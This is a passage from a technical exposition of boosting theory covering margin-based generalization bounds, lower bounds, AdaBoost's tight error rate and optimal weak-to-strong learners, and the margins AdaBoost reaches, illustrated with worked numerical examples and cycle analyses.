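Later papers call this the kth margin bound, because one can set θ to the kth smallest training margin for any k. Setting p = 0 gives Breiman's rate, and a p of constant size gives the 1998 rate. The new factor p under the square root comes from a variance. The 1998 proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the same sampling error at every frequency. Gao and Zhou used a Bernstein-type inequality, which accounts for the variance p(1 − p) of an event with frequency p. This variance is close to zero for rare events.

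With constants, their bound is 2/n plus the smallest value over θ of p + √(3μp/n) + (7μ + 3√(3μ))/(3n), where μ = (8/θ²) ln n ln(2|H|) + ln(2|H|/δ). We can apply it to the two invented votes from the previous section. Vote A had margins of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 on 1%, 4% and 95% of the examples, while vote B had a margin of 0.1 on all of them. With a million base classifiers, ten million examples and δ = 0.01, the bounds are:

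| | Vote A | Vote B |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 bound | 0.033 | 0.063 |
| Breiman's bound | 0.405 | 0.108 |
| Gao and Zhou's bound | 0.023 | 0.044 |

Breiman's bound is lower for vote B, which has the larger minimum margin. The other two bounds are lower for vote A, and Gao and Zhou's is the lowest of the three for both votes. The sharpest available bound therefore no longer depended on the minimum margin alone.

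Gao and Zhou called this a complete answer to Breiman's doubt. It answers his argument, which relied on the sharper bound, but it does not establish why arc-gv predicted worse, since the best bounds for AdaBoost and arc-gv are, as they note, both of order ln n/n. With enough data, the minimum margin also becomes decisive in their bound, which at ten billion examples is 0.00025 for vote A and 0.00006 for vote B.

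Another of Gao and Zhou's theorems includes the average margin and a quantity related to the variance of the margins, and its bound tightens as the average rises. Its leading constant is 144, compared with 8 in the bound above, so the theorem is useful for identifying relevant features of the margin distribution rather than for its numerical values. The average alone would not be enough, as Gao and Zhou illustrate with three voting classifiers that have the same average margin but error rates of 1/2, 1/3 and 0.

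### How far any margin bound can go

Until 2019 nobody knew whether these upper bounds could shrink much further. Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues (2019), in *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers*, proved the first lower bounds. For any margin θ below 1/40 (and not extremely small) and any fraction τ up to 0.49, they constructed a set of base classifiers with the following property. Whatever learning algorithm one uses, there is a data distribution on which, with probability at least 1/100,

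- some vote has a margin of at least θ on all but a fraction τ of the training examples, and
- the classifier that the algorithm outputs has an error of at least τ + Ω(K + √(τK)).

Here Ω(…) means "at least a constant multiple of". The number of training examples must be at least of order ln|H|/θ², since otherwise K would exceed 1.

The term K comes from rare points. One point has most of the probability, and each of the others has probability 1/(10n) and a label fixed in advance by a coin toss. A sample of n examples misses each rare point with a probability of about 90%, and no algorithm can do better than guessing on the points it misses. With s rare points, the expected error is therefore about 0.045 s/n. Some vote must still fit the sampled labels with margin θ, which limits s to about ln|H|/θ² in this construction, so the error is of order K.

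Grønlund and colleagues used noisy labels for the square-root term. Suppose a point has the label +1 with probability either (1 + α)/2 or (1 − α)/2. Finding out which probability is correct takes about 1/α² observations of that point, and they chose α just small enough that the sample usually contains too few.

Their second theorem raises the lower bound to τ + Ω(K ln n + √(τK)), which differs from Gao and Zhou's upper bound only by a factor of √(ln n) in the second term. But it no longer covers every algorithm, because it proves only that some vote with the stated margins has an error this large, and AdaBoost might never produce that vote. Margin bounds hold for all votes at once, so this one vote is still enough to rule out any margin bound lower than its error.

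Lower bounds of this kind limit what a theorem can guarantee from p, θ, |H| and n alone. They do not predict the error on a particular problem, where the data may be far easier than the data constructed for the proof. A sharper guarantee would have to use other information, such as properties of the data, the algorithm or the base classifiers.

Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting*, found one setting where such information helps. They compared AdaBoost with LightGBM, a widely used boosting program whose trees output real numbers. On a dataset of forest types, AdaBoost had much larger margins, yet LightGBM had a slightly lower test error. When rescaled to the range from −1 to 1, the outputs of LightGBM's trees were near zero for almost all examples, with only about one in 5,000 above 0.95 in absolute value. Adding such trees lowers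 the normalised margins without changing the predictions much.

The refined bound replaces the factor 1/θ² in Gao and Zhou's formula with a quantity that can be as small as 1/θ when most base classifiers output values close to the vote's output. Its ranking of the two programs matched their test errors much more closely. The known lower-bound constructions do not rule out this improvement, because their base classifiers output only +1 or −1.

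### A matching bound for finite classes

The same 2020 paper raised the lower bound to

p + Ω(√(pK ln(1/p)) + K ln n)

and conjectured that a matching upper bound exists. Larsen and Schalburg proved it in November 2025. For every θ with K < 1/e, all votes satisfy

generalisation error ≤ p + O(√(pK ln(e/p)) + K ln(1/K)).

They also noted that the 2020 proof gives ln(1/K) in place of ln n, so the two bounds agree up to constants. The only exception is when the training set size n exceeds 2 raised to a power of |H|, which the lower bound does not cover.

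Their proof begins with the poll g of the vote f, as in 1998. The difference between the generalisation error of f and its training fraction p equals the sum of three differences:

1. the probability that a new example has margin at most θ/2 under g, minus the fraction of training examples for which this is true;
2. the probability that a new example has margin above θ/2 under g but at most 0 under f, minus the fraction of training examples with margin above θ/2 under g but at most θ under f;
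3. the fraction of training examples with margin at most θ/2 under g but above θ under f, minus the probability that a new example has margin at most θ/2 under g but above 0 under f.

The 1998 proof drops the subtracted terms in lines 2 and 3, which is valid for an upper bound. This leaves two polling errors of at most exp(−Nθ²/8) each. To make them negligible, the poll size N has to grow with ln n.

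Larsen and Schalburg kept the subtracted terms. The chance that a poll strays depends only on the example's margin under f, so each of the two lines is at most the difference between two averages of the same function of the margin, one over new examples and one over training examples. These averages are close if the function is not too steep. The natural function has a jump, which they replaced with a ramp between margin 0 and margin θ. The function's slope is then at most of order exp(−Nθ²/c)/θ for a constant c, and a Rademacher argument bounds the difference by about exp(−Nθ²/c) · √K.

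The extra factor √K allows a smaller poll, with N of order ln(e/p)/θ² instead of ln n/θ². With a million examples and p = 5%, this replaces ln n ≈ 13.8 with ln(e/p) ≈ 4.0, which shrinks the square-root term by a factor of about 1.9 if the constants are equal. Larsen and Schalburg concede that the gap they closed was small, but closing it established that no theorem based only on these quantities can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor.

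### Infinite classes

The matter is less settled for classes of VC dimension d. Breiman's and Gao and Zhou's bounds for these classes contain two logarithms, as the 1998 theorem does. For p = 0, their bounds are of order K ln(n/d) ln n, where K = d/(θ²n).

Høgsgaard and Larsen (2025), in *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers*, reduced this almost to a single logarithm:

generalisation error ≤ p + O(√(pKΓ) + KΓ), with Γ = ln(1/K) · (ln ln(1/K))².

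They used a ghost sample, an imaginary second sample from the same source that stands in for new examples. They replaced the infinitely many votes with a finite set that approximates every vote on both samples. The lower bound for finite classes carries over with d in place of ln|H|, so the term KΓ was too large by at most the squared double logarithm. When Larsen and Schalburg wrote, it was still unknown whether the Γ under the square root can shrink to ln(e/p), as it can for finite classes.

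### AdaBoost's own worst case

AdaBoost needs only the case p = 0. If the weak learner has advantage γ on every weighting, then after ln(n)/γ² rounds all training margins exceed γ/2, so a bound on votes with large minimum margins becomes a bound on AdaBoost. In July 2026, Mikael Møller Høgsgaard proved in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting generalisation error is at most of order

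d ln(nγ²/d) / (nγ²) + ln(1/δ)/n.

The proof removes the double logarithm by changing the ghost sample. Let ε be the error bound to be proved, up to constants. The bad event is that some vote has margins above θ on all n training examples but an error of at least ε. In the usual argument, the ghost sample also has n examples, and such a vote makes mistakes on only some of them. Høgsgaard instead drew a ghost sample of m = εn/2 examples, rounded down, and required the vote to be wrong or tied on every one. For a vote with error at least ε, this has probability at least ε^m. So the probability of the bad event is at most ε^(−m) times the probability that some vote has margins above θ on the whole training sample and at most 0 on the whole ghost sample.

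To bound that second probability, we pool all n + m examples. They come from the same source, so every choice of m examples is equally likely to be the ghost sample. A choice is admissible if some vote gives the chosen examples margins of at most 0 and all the others margins above θ. We then count the admissible choices.

Suppose admissible choices can divide some k examples of the pool in every possible way. Each of the k examples gets a sign σ by coin toss, with −1 for "ghost" and +1 for "training". For every pattern of signs, some vote has a margin above θ wherever σ = +1 and at most 0 wherever σ = −1, so σ(margin − θ/2) is at least θ/2 on each of the k examples. When we average over all patterns, the constant θ/2 inside the bracket cancels, so the average best correlation between a vote and random signs is at least θ/2. This average is the Rademacher complexity of the votes. It is no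 larger than that of the base classifiers, which is at most of order √(d/k) for a class of VC dimension d. Hence k is at most of order d/θ².

The argument requires every example in the pool to have a margin outside the gap between 0 and θ, but an ordinary ghost sample would contain many examples with margins inside it.

The family of admissible choices thus has a VC dimension of at most D = c·d/θ² for a constant c. A standard counting result, Sauer's lemma, limits it to (e(n + m)/D)^D members, out of at least ((n + m)/m)^m possible choices. Combining this with the factor ε^(−m) gives

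probability of the event to exclude ≤ (e(n + m)/D)^D · 2^(−m).

Since m is about εn/2, the right-hand side falls below δ once ε is of order (D/n) ln(n/D) + ln(1/δ)/n. Setting θ = γ/2 gives the stated rate. The rate has only one logarithm because the proof counts choices of examples directly, without a poll or an approximating set of votes. The idea for the proof came out of work with OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5, and the paper acknowledges the model's contribution as significant.

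*AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner* (Høgsgaard, Larsen and Ritzert, 2023) proves the matching lower bound using about n/ln(nγ²/d) equally likely points, all labelled +1. A sample of n examples contains most of these points many times but still misses on the order of d/γ² of them. AdaBoost gives every training example a positive weight in every round, so an adversarial weak learner can identify the missing points. It then returns base classifiers that have advantage γ on the weighted training set but are wrong on slightly more than half of a fixed set of missing points.

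When the weights are spread too widely for such classifiers to exist, the weak learner returns a special classifier that misclassifies only on the order of d/γ² points. If AdaBoost gives this classifier a large vote weight, the vote makes the same mistakes. If not, the vote is wrong on many of the missing points. In both cases the vote misclassifies on the order of d/γ² points, and dividing by the total number of points gives an error rate of order d ln(nγ²/d)/(nγ²).

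The lower bound holds for γ ≤ c₁, d ≥ c₂ ln(1/γ) and c₃d/γ² ≤ n ≤ exp(exp(c₄d)), where c₁ to c₄ are positive constants. The upper limit on n hardly matters in practice. A more important restriction is that the bound assumes an adversarial weak learner, which returns hypotheses chosen to be wrong on unseen points. Ordinary tree-growing programs don't choose trees this way, so AdaBoost's error on real data can be far lower than this rate.

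### Removing the last logarithm

Other algorithms have a better guarantee from the same weak learner. Larsen and Ritzert (2022), in *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning*, proved that the best possible rate is

d/(nγ²) + ln(1/δ)/n,

up to constants. Their lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, even one with unlimited computing time that knows the distribution of the objects and lacks only the rule that labels them. It requires γ to lie between 2^(−d) and 1/80.

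Their algorithm trains large-margin votes on many overlapping parts of the training set and takes a majority vote among them, a "majority of majorities". Each of these votes needs only a modest guarantee, an error of at most 1/200. Larsen and Ritzert proved that on the order of d/γ² + ln(1/δ) examples with margins of at least γ are enough for this, with no logarithmic factor on the d/γ² term. The algorithm then reaches the optimal error rate by combining the votes with a scheme that Steve Hanneke had devised for a related problem. The original version is slow because it needs about n^0.79 parts. Larsen later showed that random resamples work too, and that their number need only be proportional to ln(n/δ). A 2024 paper reduced the number to five separate parts, with a guarantee on the expected error.

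Høgsgaard and Larsen reduced the number of AdaBoost runs to three. They train each run on an independent sample and let the three resulting classifiers vote with equal weight. The expected error over the draw of the samples is of order d/(nγ²). Splitting one training set into thirds changes only the constant in this bound. The 2023 construction suggests why voting helps. Its weak learner can place mistakes only on points missing from the sample it receives, and different samples miss mostly different points, so two of the three classifiers seldom err together.

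If there are a million examples, d = 10 and γ = 0.1, then d/(nγ²) is 0.001. The table gives the factor that multiplies this number in each guarantee, with all constants set to 1 and the δ terms left out.

| Guarantee | Factor | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost, from Gao and Zhou | ln(n/d) ln n | 159 |
| AdaBoost, from Høgsgaard and Larsen | Γ | 26 |
| AdaBoost, tight rate | ln(nγ²/d) | 6.9 |
| Optimal algorithms | 1 | 1 |

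The 2023 lower bound also covers variants designed to maximise the minimum margin, because they too run the weak learner on the full training set, so AdaBoost's failure to reach the maximum margin does not explain the remaining factor of 6.9. The extra logarithm can remain even when every training example has a large margin, so no margin bound for a single vote can remove it. The optimal algorithms still use margins to control each of their component votes, but they remove the last factor by training those votes on different data. These guarantees are all for the worst case, and they leave open whether three AdaBoost runs on a third of the data each would predict better on an ordinary problem than one run on all of it.

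## The margin AdaBoost is guaranteed to reach

AdaBoost's error bound depends on its margins growing past a fixed level, and a larger level gives a smaller bound. The largest possible level is the maximum margin ρ. How close AdaBoost comes to ρ depends on the weak learner's edge in each round, and only indirectly on the exponential loss that AdaBoost minimises.

### The exponential loss leaves the margin open

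AdaBoost reduces the exponential loss by coordinate descent, changing one vote weight at a time. The loss is the average of exp(−yF(x)), where F is the unnormalised vote total. As a base classifier's vote weight starts to rise, the loss falls at a rate equal to the loss times the classifier's edge, so the classifier with the largest edge gives the steepest descent.

Suppose the training set is separable, meaning that some vote classifies every example correctly, so ρ > 0. Take any such vote, with weights summing to 1 and minimum margin m > 0, and multiply its weights by a > 0. The predictions and margins stay the same, because the margin divides by the total weight. But yF(x) is now at least am on every example, so the loss is at most exp(−am), which tends to 0 as a grows, however small m is.

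Rudin and colleagues concluded in 2004 that a procedure can drive the exponential loss to zero and still end with an arbitrarily small margin, so AdaBoost's large margins must come from coordinate descent. In the three-example case from the first section, a vote with a smaller minimum margin can have a lower loss. The equal vote has the maximum margin of 1/3 on every example. At a total weight of 30, its loss is about 0.00005. A vote with weights 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 has margins of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.96. At a total weight of 1,000, its loss is about 0.000000001.

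Among votes with the same large total weight, the loss is lower for those with larger margins, because the example with the smallest margin dominates the average. But AdaBoost's total weight grows without limit, in steps whose size depends on the edges. In *Margins, Shrinkage, and Boosting*, Telgarsky (2013) kept the loss and the rule for choosing base classifiers but multiplied every step by a small constant. He proved that this change alone brings the margin close to the maximum.

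### A bound for every margin threshold

In Theorem 5 of their 1998 paper, Schapire and colleagues derived a guarantee from AdaBoost's steps. They extended the proof that the training error vanishes, which concerns margins of at most 0, to margins of at most θ.

Let s = α₁ + … + α_T be the total vote weight. If an example has a margin of at most θ, then yF(x) ≤ θs, so exp(θs − yF(x)) is at least 1. The fraction of such examples is therefore at most the average of exp(θs − yF(x)), which is exp(θs) times the exponential loss. The loss after T rounds is the product of the factors √(1 − rₜ²), and exp(θs) is the product of the factors exp(θαₜ). Substituting the formula for αₜ gives

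fraction of training examples with margin at most θ ≤ ∏ₜ √((1 − rₜ)^(1−θ) (1 + rₜ)^(1+θ)).

Here ∏ₜ means the product over all rounds. At θ = 0 the bound reduces to the earlier one on the training error. For larger θ each factor is larger, because exp(θαₜ) works against the falling loss. The factor for round t is below 1 exactly when θ < Υ(rₜ), where

Υ(r) = −ln(1 − r²) / ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

The function Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) increases with r. If every edge is at least ρ, then for any θ below Υ(ρ), every factor is below 1 by at least a fixed amount, so the product shrinks exponentially. Once the product falls below 1/n, no training example has a margin of θ or less. AdaBoost's minimum margin therefore eventually exceeds any given θ below Υ(ρ).

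Optimal AdaBoost meets this condition on the edges. So does AdaBoost with any weak learner that always returns a classifier with an edge of at least ρ, even if another classifier has a larger edge. We call such a weak learner adequate.

| Maximum margin ρ | ρ/2 | Guaranteed margin Υ(ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.262 |
| 0.9 | 0.450 | 0.564 |

Schapire and colleagues noted only that the product vanishes when θ is below the advantage γ. Since γ is half the guaranteed edge ρ, this gives a margin of ρ/2. Rätsch and Warmuth (2005), in *Efficient Margin Maximizing with Boosting*, gave the exact threshold Υ(ρ), from a result in Rätsch's 2001 thesis. The improvement over ρ/2 is tiny for small ρ, where Υ(ρ) is roughly ρ/2 + ρ³/12, but grows as ρ approaches 1.

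The guarantee also takes more rounds to apply as θ approaches its limit. With 1,000 examples and edges of at least 0.5, the product falls below 1/n after 49 rounds for θ = 0, 204 for θ = 0.2 and 1,061 for θ = 0.25.

Schapire and colleagues observed that, in practice, the weighted errors tend to rise from round to round and may approach 1/2, in which case the edges approach 0. The theorem is still useful if the errors rise slowly enough, because its bound is the product of the factors from each round and does not require a common lower limit on the edges, but they left open how slow the rise must be.

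### Why about half?

One can see where Υ comes from by imagining that the vote weight of hₜ grows gradually from 0 to αₜ, while the example weights adjust continuously. The edge of hₜ starts at rₜ and ends at 0, since AdaBoost always steps until hₜ has no edge left. At every moment, the logarithm of the loss falls at a rate equal to the current edge, and Υ(rₜ) is the average edge over the whole step. The edge falls slowly at first and faster later, so this average is somewhat higher than rₜ/2, which is what it would be if the edge fell in a straight line.

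This also explains why smaller steps help. A shorter step stops while the edge is still large, so the average edge over the step is closer to rₜ. Rätsch and Warmuth showed that this raises the guaranteed margin. With edges of at least 0.5, the guaranteed margin is 0.262 for AdaBoost's full steps, 0.388 for half steps and 0.479 for steps a tenth of the full length. It tends to 0.5 as the steps shrink to zero, but the number of rounds needed grows.

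### The smooth margin

Theorem 5 only limits the margin from below. To find the margin that AdaBoost actually reaches, Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies (2007), in *Analysis of Boosting Algorithms Using the Smooth Margin Function*, used a quantity that approximates the minimum margin but is easier to follow from round to round. The smooth margin is

G = −ln(Σᵢ exp(−yᵢF(xᵢ))) / s,

where the sum runs over the training examples. The largest term in this sum comes from the smallest margin μ and equals exp(−μs). The whole sum is larger than this term and at most n times as large, so

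μ − (ln n)/s ≤ G < μ.

When s is small, G depends on all the margins. As s grows, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the sum, and G approaches μ. After three rounds on the three-example case, G is −0.35 while the minimum margin is 0.05, so the approximation is still poor. But if the edges are at least ρ, AdaBoost increases s by at least a fixed amount in every round, so the gap tends to zero.

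Unlike the minimum margin, G has a simple formula in terms of the edges. Before the first round, the sum equals n. Round t multiplies it by √(1 − rₜ²), which is exp(−αₜΥ(rₜ)). After T rounds, therefore,

G = (α₁Υ(r₁) + … + α_TΥ(r_T) − ln n) / (α₁ + … + α_T).

Apart from the term ln n, whose effect fades, this is a weighted average of the values Υ(rₜ). A new round raises an average only if the new value is above it. Accordingly, Rudin and colleagues proved that G rises in a round if Υ(rₜ) is greater than the current G, and falls if it is smaller. AdaBoost can thus make the smooth margin worse in some rounds even as the exponential loss falls in every round. (They also designed two boosting algorithms that raise G in every round once it is positive.)

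### From edges to margins

The formula leads almost directly to their bounded-edges theorem. Suppose that all edges lie between a and a + σ, where a is at least ρ. Then every Υ(rₜ) lies between Υ(a) and Υ(a + σ), and so does any weighted average of these values. As the number of rounds grows, the term with ln n disappears and G merges with the minimum margin. AdaBoost's margin therefore ends up in the interval

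[Υ(a), Υ(a + σ)].

The edges of the early rounds do not matter, because their share of the average shrinks to zero. In *Precise Statements of Convergence for AdaBoost and arc-gv*, Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies (2006) suggested using the theorem during a run to predict the final margin from the range of recent edges, which gives a precise prediction when that range is narrow.

In the three-example case, AdaBoost reaches the maximum margin even though Theorem 5 guarantees much less. Here ρ is 1/3, so the theorem guarantees a margin of only Υ(1/3) = 0.170. But the edges rise above 1/3 after the first round. Continuing the run by hand gives edges of 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/5, 5/8, 8/13 and so on, which approach 0.618. Since Υ(0.618) = 0.333, the margin tends to 1/3, the maximum.

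More generally, AdaBoost reaches the maximum margin ρ exactly when the weighted average of Υ(rₜ) tends to ρ. This requires edges well above ρ. If the edges stay close to ρ, the margin tends to Υ(ρ), the minimum that AdaBoost is guaranteed to reach.

### A training set where AdaBoost gets only the guarantee

The margin Υ(ρ) is tight if no larger margin can be guaranteed under the same conditions. Proving this requires a training set and an adequate weak learner whose edges stay as close to ρ as desired. Rudin and colleagues constructed these for every ρ between 0 and 1. The following version has ρ = 0.5 and edges between 0.5 and 0.51.

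The base classifiers produce every possible pattern of right and wrong answers on the 620 training examples with at most 465 right, which is three quarters of them. Each base classifier therefore has an average margin of at most 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and so does any vote. The minimum margin cannot exceed the average, so ρ is at most 0.5. By symmetry, an equal vote of all the classifiers with exactly 465 right answers gives every example a margin of 0.5, so ρ is exactly 0.5.

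In each round, the weak learner sorts the examples from heaviest to lightest. It returns a classifier that is right on just enough of the heaviest examples to bring the edge to 0.5 and wrong on the rest. The classifier is never right on more than 465 examples, because the heaviest three quarters of the examples always carry at least three quarters of the weight.

The last example added is the only one that can push the edge above 0.5, so the edge exceeds 0.5 by at most twice that example's weight. No single weight becomes large, because AdaBoost lowers the weights of the heavy examples, which the classifier gets right, and raises those of the light ones. A light example may become heavier than a previously heavy one, but by a factor of at most (1 + 0.51)/(1 − 0.51), or about 3.08. The heaviest example therefore never weighs more than about 3.08 times as much as the lightest. Its weight is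 at most 3.08/620, or just under 0.005, so the edge exceeds 0.5 by less than 0.01.

By the bounded-edges theorem, AdaBoost's final margin lies between Υ(0.5) = 0.262 and Υ(0.51) = 0.268, although a margin of 0.5 is possible. Larger training sets allow a smaller overshoot, which brings the margin as close to 0.262 as one likes.

An optimal weak learner would do much better with the same examples and base classifiers. It would always choose a classifier that is wrong on the 155 lightest examples. Its edge would be 0.667 in the second round and would approach 0.839 in later rounds. Since Υ(0.839) = 0.5, the margin would tend to the maximum.

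### Adequate and optimal weak learners

Smaller edges give smaller values of Υ(rₜ), and the final margin is the average of these values. A weak learner that returns merely adequate classifiers can therefore make AdaBoost miss almost half of the available margin. The training error still reaches zero, so it does not reveal the shortfall on its own.

Rätsch and Warmuth found the same difference on random data. They generated 300 problems, each with 10 to 200 training examples and 10,000 random base classifiers. They ran AdaBoost for 10,000 rounds, selecting either the classifier with the largest edge or the one with the smallest edge still above ρ. The margins came close to the maximum under the first rule and lay very near Υ(ρ) under the second. Because the labels were also random, the experiment has no bearing on test error.

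The second rule is deliberately contrived, and a practical tree-growing program would seldom follow it. But such programs do not search all possible trees, so the trees they find usually have edges below the largest available. The construction with 620 examples does not show how low the margin can go when the weak learner is optimal. Optimal AdaBoost reached ρ in most early experiments, but it does not always do so. The 2004 paper by Rudin and colleagues contains a counterexample with eight training examples.

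Choosing the largest edge in the current round may also not be the best way to keep later edges large, because every choice changes the example weights for the rounds that follow. Rudin and colleagues asked in 2007 whether another selection rule would always lead AdaBoost to the maximum margin, and they expected that such a rule would have to plan ahead.

### The cost in the error bounds

The margin bounds grow with K = ln|H|/(θ²n). If a vote attains the maximum margin ρ, we can set θ just below ρ. For AdaBoost with an adequate weak learner, we can set θ to at least a value just below Υ(ρ), where Υ(ρ) > ρ/2. Using this smaller θ multiplies K by (ρ/Υ(ρ))², which is always less than 4. The factor is 3.99 for ρ = 0.1, 3.65 for ρ = 0.5 and 2.55 for ρ = 0.9.

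The 1998 bound grows with √K, so it at most doubles. The sharper bounds for votes whose training margins all exceed θ have a main term of K times a logarithm, which grows by at most about a factor of four. For example, the tight bound of Larsen and Schalburg is of order K ln(1/K) for such votes. With a million base classifiers, a million examples and ρ = 0.5, this expression rises from 0.0005 to 0.0017, a factor of about 3.2. This is less than the factor of 3.65 by which K grows, because the logarithm shrinks as K grows.

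K also depends on n, so a vote with half the margin needs four times as many training examples to keep K the same. That could matter a great deal in practice, but the bound still shrinks at the same rate as n grows. A proof that ignores constant factors therefore gives the same result for AdaBoost as for an algorithm that attains ρ.

The limit of four depends on an adequate weak learner. If ρ is 0.5 but the weak learner's edges stay near 0.2, AdaBoost's margin tends to about Υ(0.2) = 0.10, and K is about 25 times larger than at the maximum margin.

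The comparison also uses only the minimum margin. If most of AdaBoost's training margins are well above Υ(ρ), its best bound can be lower than that of a vote with the maximum margin, as with votes A and B earlier.

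## Exact examples in which AdaBoost misses the maximum margin

Before 2004, the evidence suggested that optimal AdaBoost, in which the weak learner always returns the classifier with the largest edge, always reaches the maximum margin ρ. In 1998, Adam Grove and Dale Schuurmans compared AdaBoost with algorithms that compute ρ by linear programming (LP). AdaBoost's margins were almost as large after many rounds, and Grove and Schuurmans wondered whether it was simply a "general, albeit very slow, LP solver". Rätsch and Warmuth also found margins close to ρ when they ran optimal AdaBoost on random problems. They conjectured that AdaBoost can miss ρ when the weak learner returns adequate classifiers rather than the best ones.

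Rudin, Daubechies and Schapire (2003), in *On the Dynamics of Boosting*, proved this conjecture with a table of four examples and five classifiers, but they still leaned towards the view that optimal AdaBoost maximises the margin. They had noticed that AdaBoost selects the same base classifier as an algorithm that directly increases the smooth margin, and they took this as further support for that view. A year later, they found a counterexample with eight examples and eight classifiers.

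Numerical runs could not settle whether AdaBoost always reaches the maximum margin ρ, because a run whose margin is still slowly approaching ρ looks much like one whose margin has converged to a value slightly below it. A proof requires a case in which the margin AdaBoost converges to can be calculated exactly. Rudin and colleagues found such cases by tracking the example weights instead of the margins.

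### A map from one set of example weights to the next

Suppose AdaBoost selects classifier j in round t, with edge r. Step 5 of the algorithm multiplies the weight of example i by exp(−Mᵢⱼα) and divides it by Z, where exp(α) = √((1 + r)/(1 − r)) and Z = √((1 − r)(1 + r)). For an example that j gets right, the combined factor is

√((1 − r)/(1 + r)) / √((1 − r)(1 + r)) = 1/(1 + r).

For an example that j gets wrong, the same calculation gives 1/(1 − r). Since Mᵢⱼ is +1 or −1, one formula covers both:

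Dₜ₊₁(i) = Dₜ(i) / (1 + Mᵢⱼ r).

This is an iterated map, a rule that AdaBoost applies repeatedly, each time to the previous output. The map doesn't include the vote weights or the margins. Given a rule for breaking ties, the current example weights alone determine every later choice.

As the first section showed, this update always brings the edge of the classifier just selected to zero.

If ρ is positive, every edge is at least ρ, so each positive weight grows or shrinks by a definite factor in every round. The weights can never come to rest. The most regular thing they can do is repeat, returning to the same values after some number of rounds T. For that to happen, the factors applied to each example of positive weight must cancel over the T rounds:

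(1 + Mᵢⱼ₁r₁)(1 + Mᵢⱼ₂r₂) ⋯ (1 + Mᵢⱼ_T r_T) = 1,

where j₁, …, j_T are the classifiers selected. This is the cycle condition. It turns a question about infinitely many rounds into a few equations.

### The three-example case

The case from the first section has three classifiers, A, B and C, each wrong on a different example. Suppose AdaBoost selects them in turn, with edges r₁, r₂ and r₃. The cycle condition for the three examples reads

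(1 − r₁)(1 + r₂)(1 + r₃) = 1,
(1 + r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 + r₃) = 1,
(1 + r₁)(1 + r₂)(1 − r₃) = 1.

The first two equations give (1 − r₁)(1 + r₂) = (1 + r₁)(1 − r₂), so r₁ = r₂. Similarly, r₂ = r₃. Writing r for the common edge, we get (1 − r)(1 + r)² = 1, which simplifies to r² + r = 1. The positive solution is r = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, which is the golden ratio minus one. This value determines the weights in the cycle.

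| Selected | Weight of example 1 | Weight of example 2 | Weight of example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3 − √5)/4 ≈ 0.191 | (√5 − 1)/4 ≈ 0.309 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/2 | 0.191 | 0.309 |
| C | 0.309 | 1/2 | 0.191 |

After C the weights are back in the first row. In each row AdaBoost selects the classifier that is wrong on the lightest example.

The existence of a cycle does not guarantee that AdaBoost enters it, but here we can track the weights from round to round. From round 2 on, the example misclassified in the previous round has weight 1/2. If the current edge is r, the lightest example has weight (1 − r)/2 and the remaining one has weight r/2. The update raises the lightest to 1/2 and lowers the remaining one to r/(2(1 + r)), which makes it the new lightest. The next edge is therefore 1 − r/(1 + r) = 1/(1 + r).

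From the edge of 1/2 in round 2, this rule produces the edges listed in the previous section, which are ratios of successive Fibonacci numbers. Their distance from 0.618 shrinks by more than half each round. Rudin and colleagues proved that AdaBoost always ends up in this cycle or its mirror image (A, C, B), depending on how it breaks the first ties.

Once the edges are equal, each classifier gains the same vote weight, about 0.72, every third round. Each classifier's share of the vote therefore tends to one third, which gives every example the maximum margin of 1/3. AdaBoost can also reach the maximum margin with m examples and m classifiers that each misclassify a different example. There are at least (m − 1)! stable cycles, one for each order of selection, and each leads to the maximum margin of 1 − 2/m.

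### An eight-example case where AdaBoost falls short

The counterexample is the following table M, with a column for each of eight classifiers.

| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
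| 5 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 6 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 8 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The maximum margin is ρ = 3/8. Suppose the eight classifiers have vote weights (2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1)/16. Classifiers 1, 6 and 7 misclassify example 1, and their combined weight is (2 + 2 + 1)/16 = 5/16, so the example's margin is 11/16 − 5/16 = 3/8. The −1 entries in every other row also have a total weight of exactly 5/16, so every example has margin 3/8 and ρ is at least 3/8.

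An upper bound on ρ comes from giving the eight examples the weights (2, 3, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3, 1)/16. The −1 entries in every column then carry 5/16 of the weight, so every classifier has an edge of 3/8. For any weighting of the examples, no vote can have a minimum margin above the largest edge, so ρ is at most 3/8.

AdaBoost starts with a weight of 1/8 on each example. Classifiers 1, 3, 4 and 7 each make two mistakes and tie with an edge of 1/2. If we choose classifier 1, there are no ties in the next rounds.

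| Round | Selected | Its edge | Next-largest edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 (3, 4 and 7) |
| 2 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.500 (2 and 8) |
| 3 | 2 | 0.700 | 0.600 (4) |
| 4 | 1 | 0.647 | 0.529 (7) |
| 5 | 3 | 0.643 | 0.583 (8) |
| 6 | 2 | 0.630 | 0.572 (4) |

AdaBoost has already begun to repeat the sequence 1, 3, 2. Among these three classifiers, only the first is wrong on examples 1 and 2, only the second on examples 3, 4 and 5, and only the third on examples 6 and 7. None is wrong on example 8, so its weight shrinks in every round and tends to zero.

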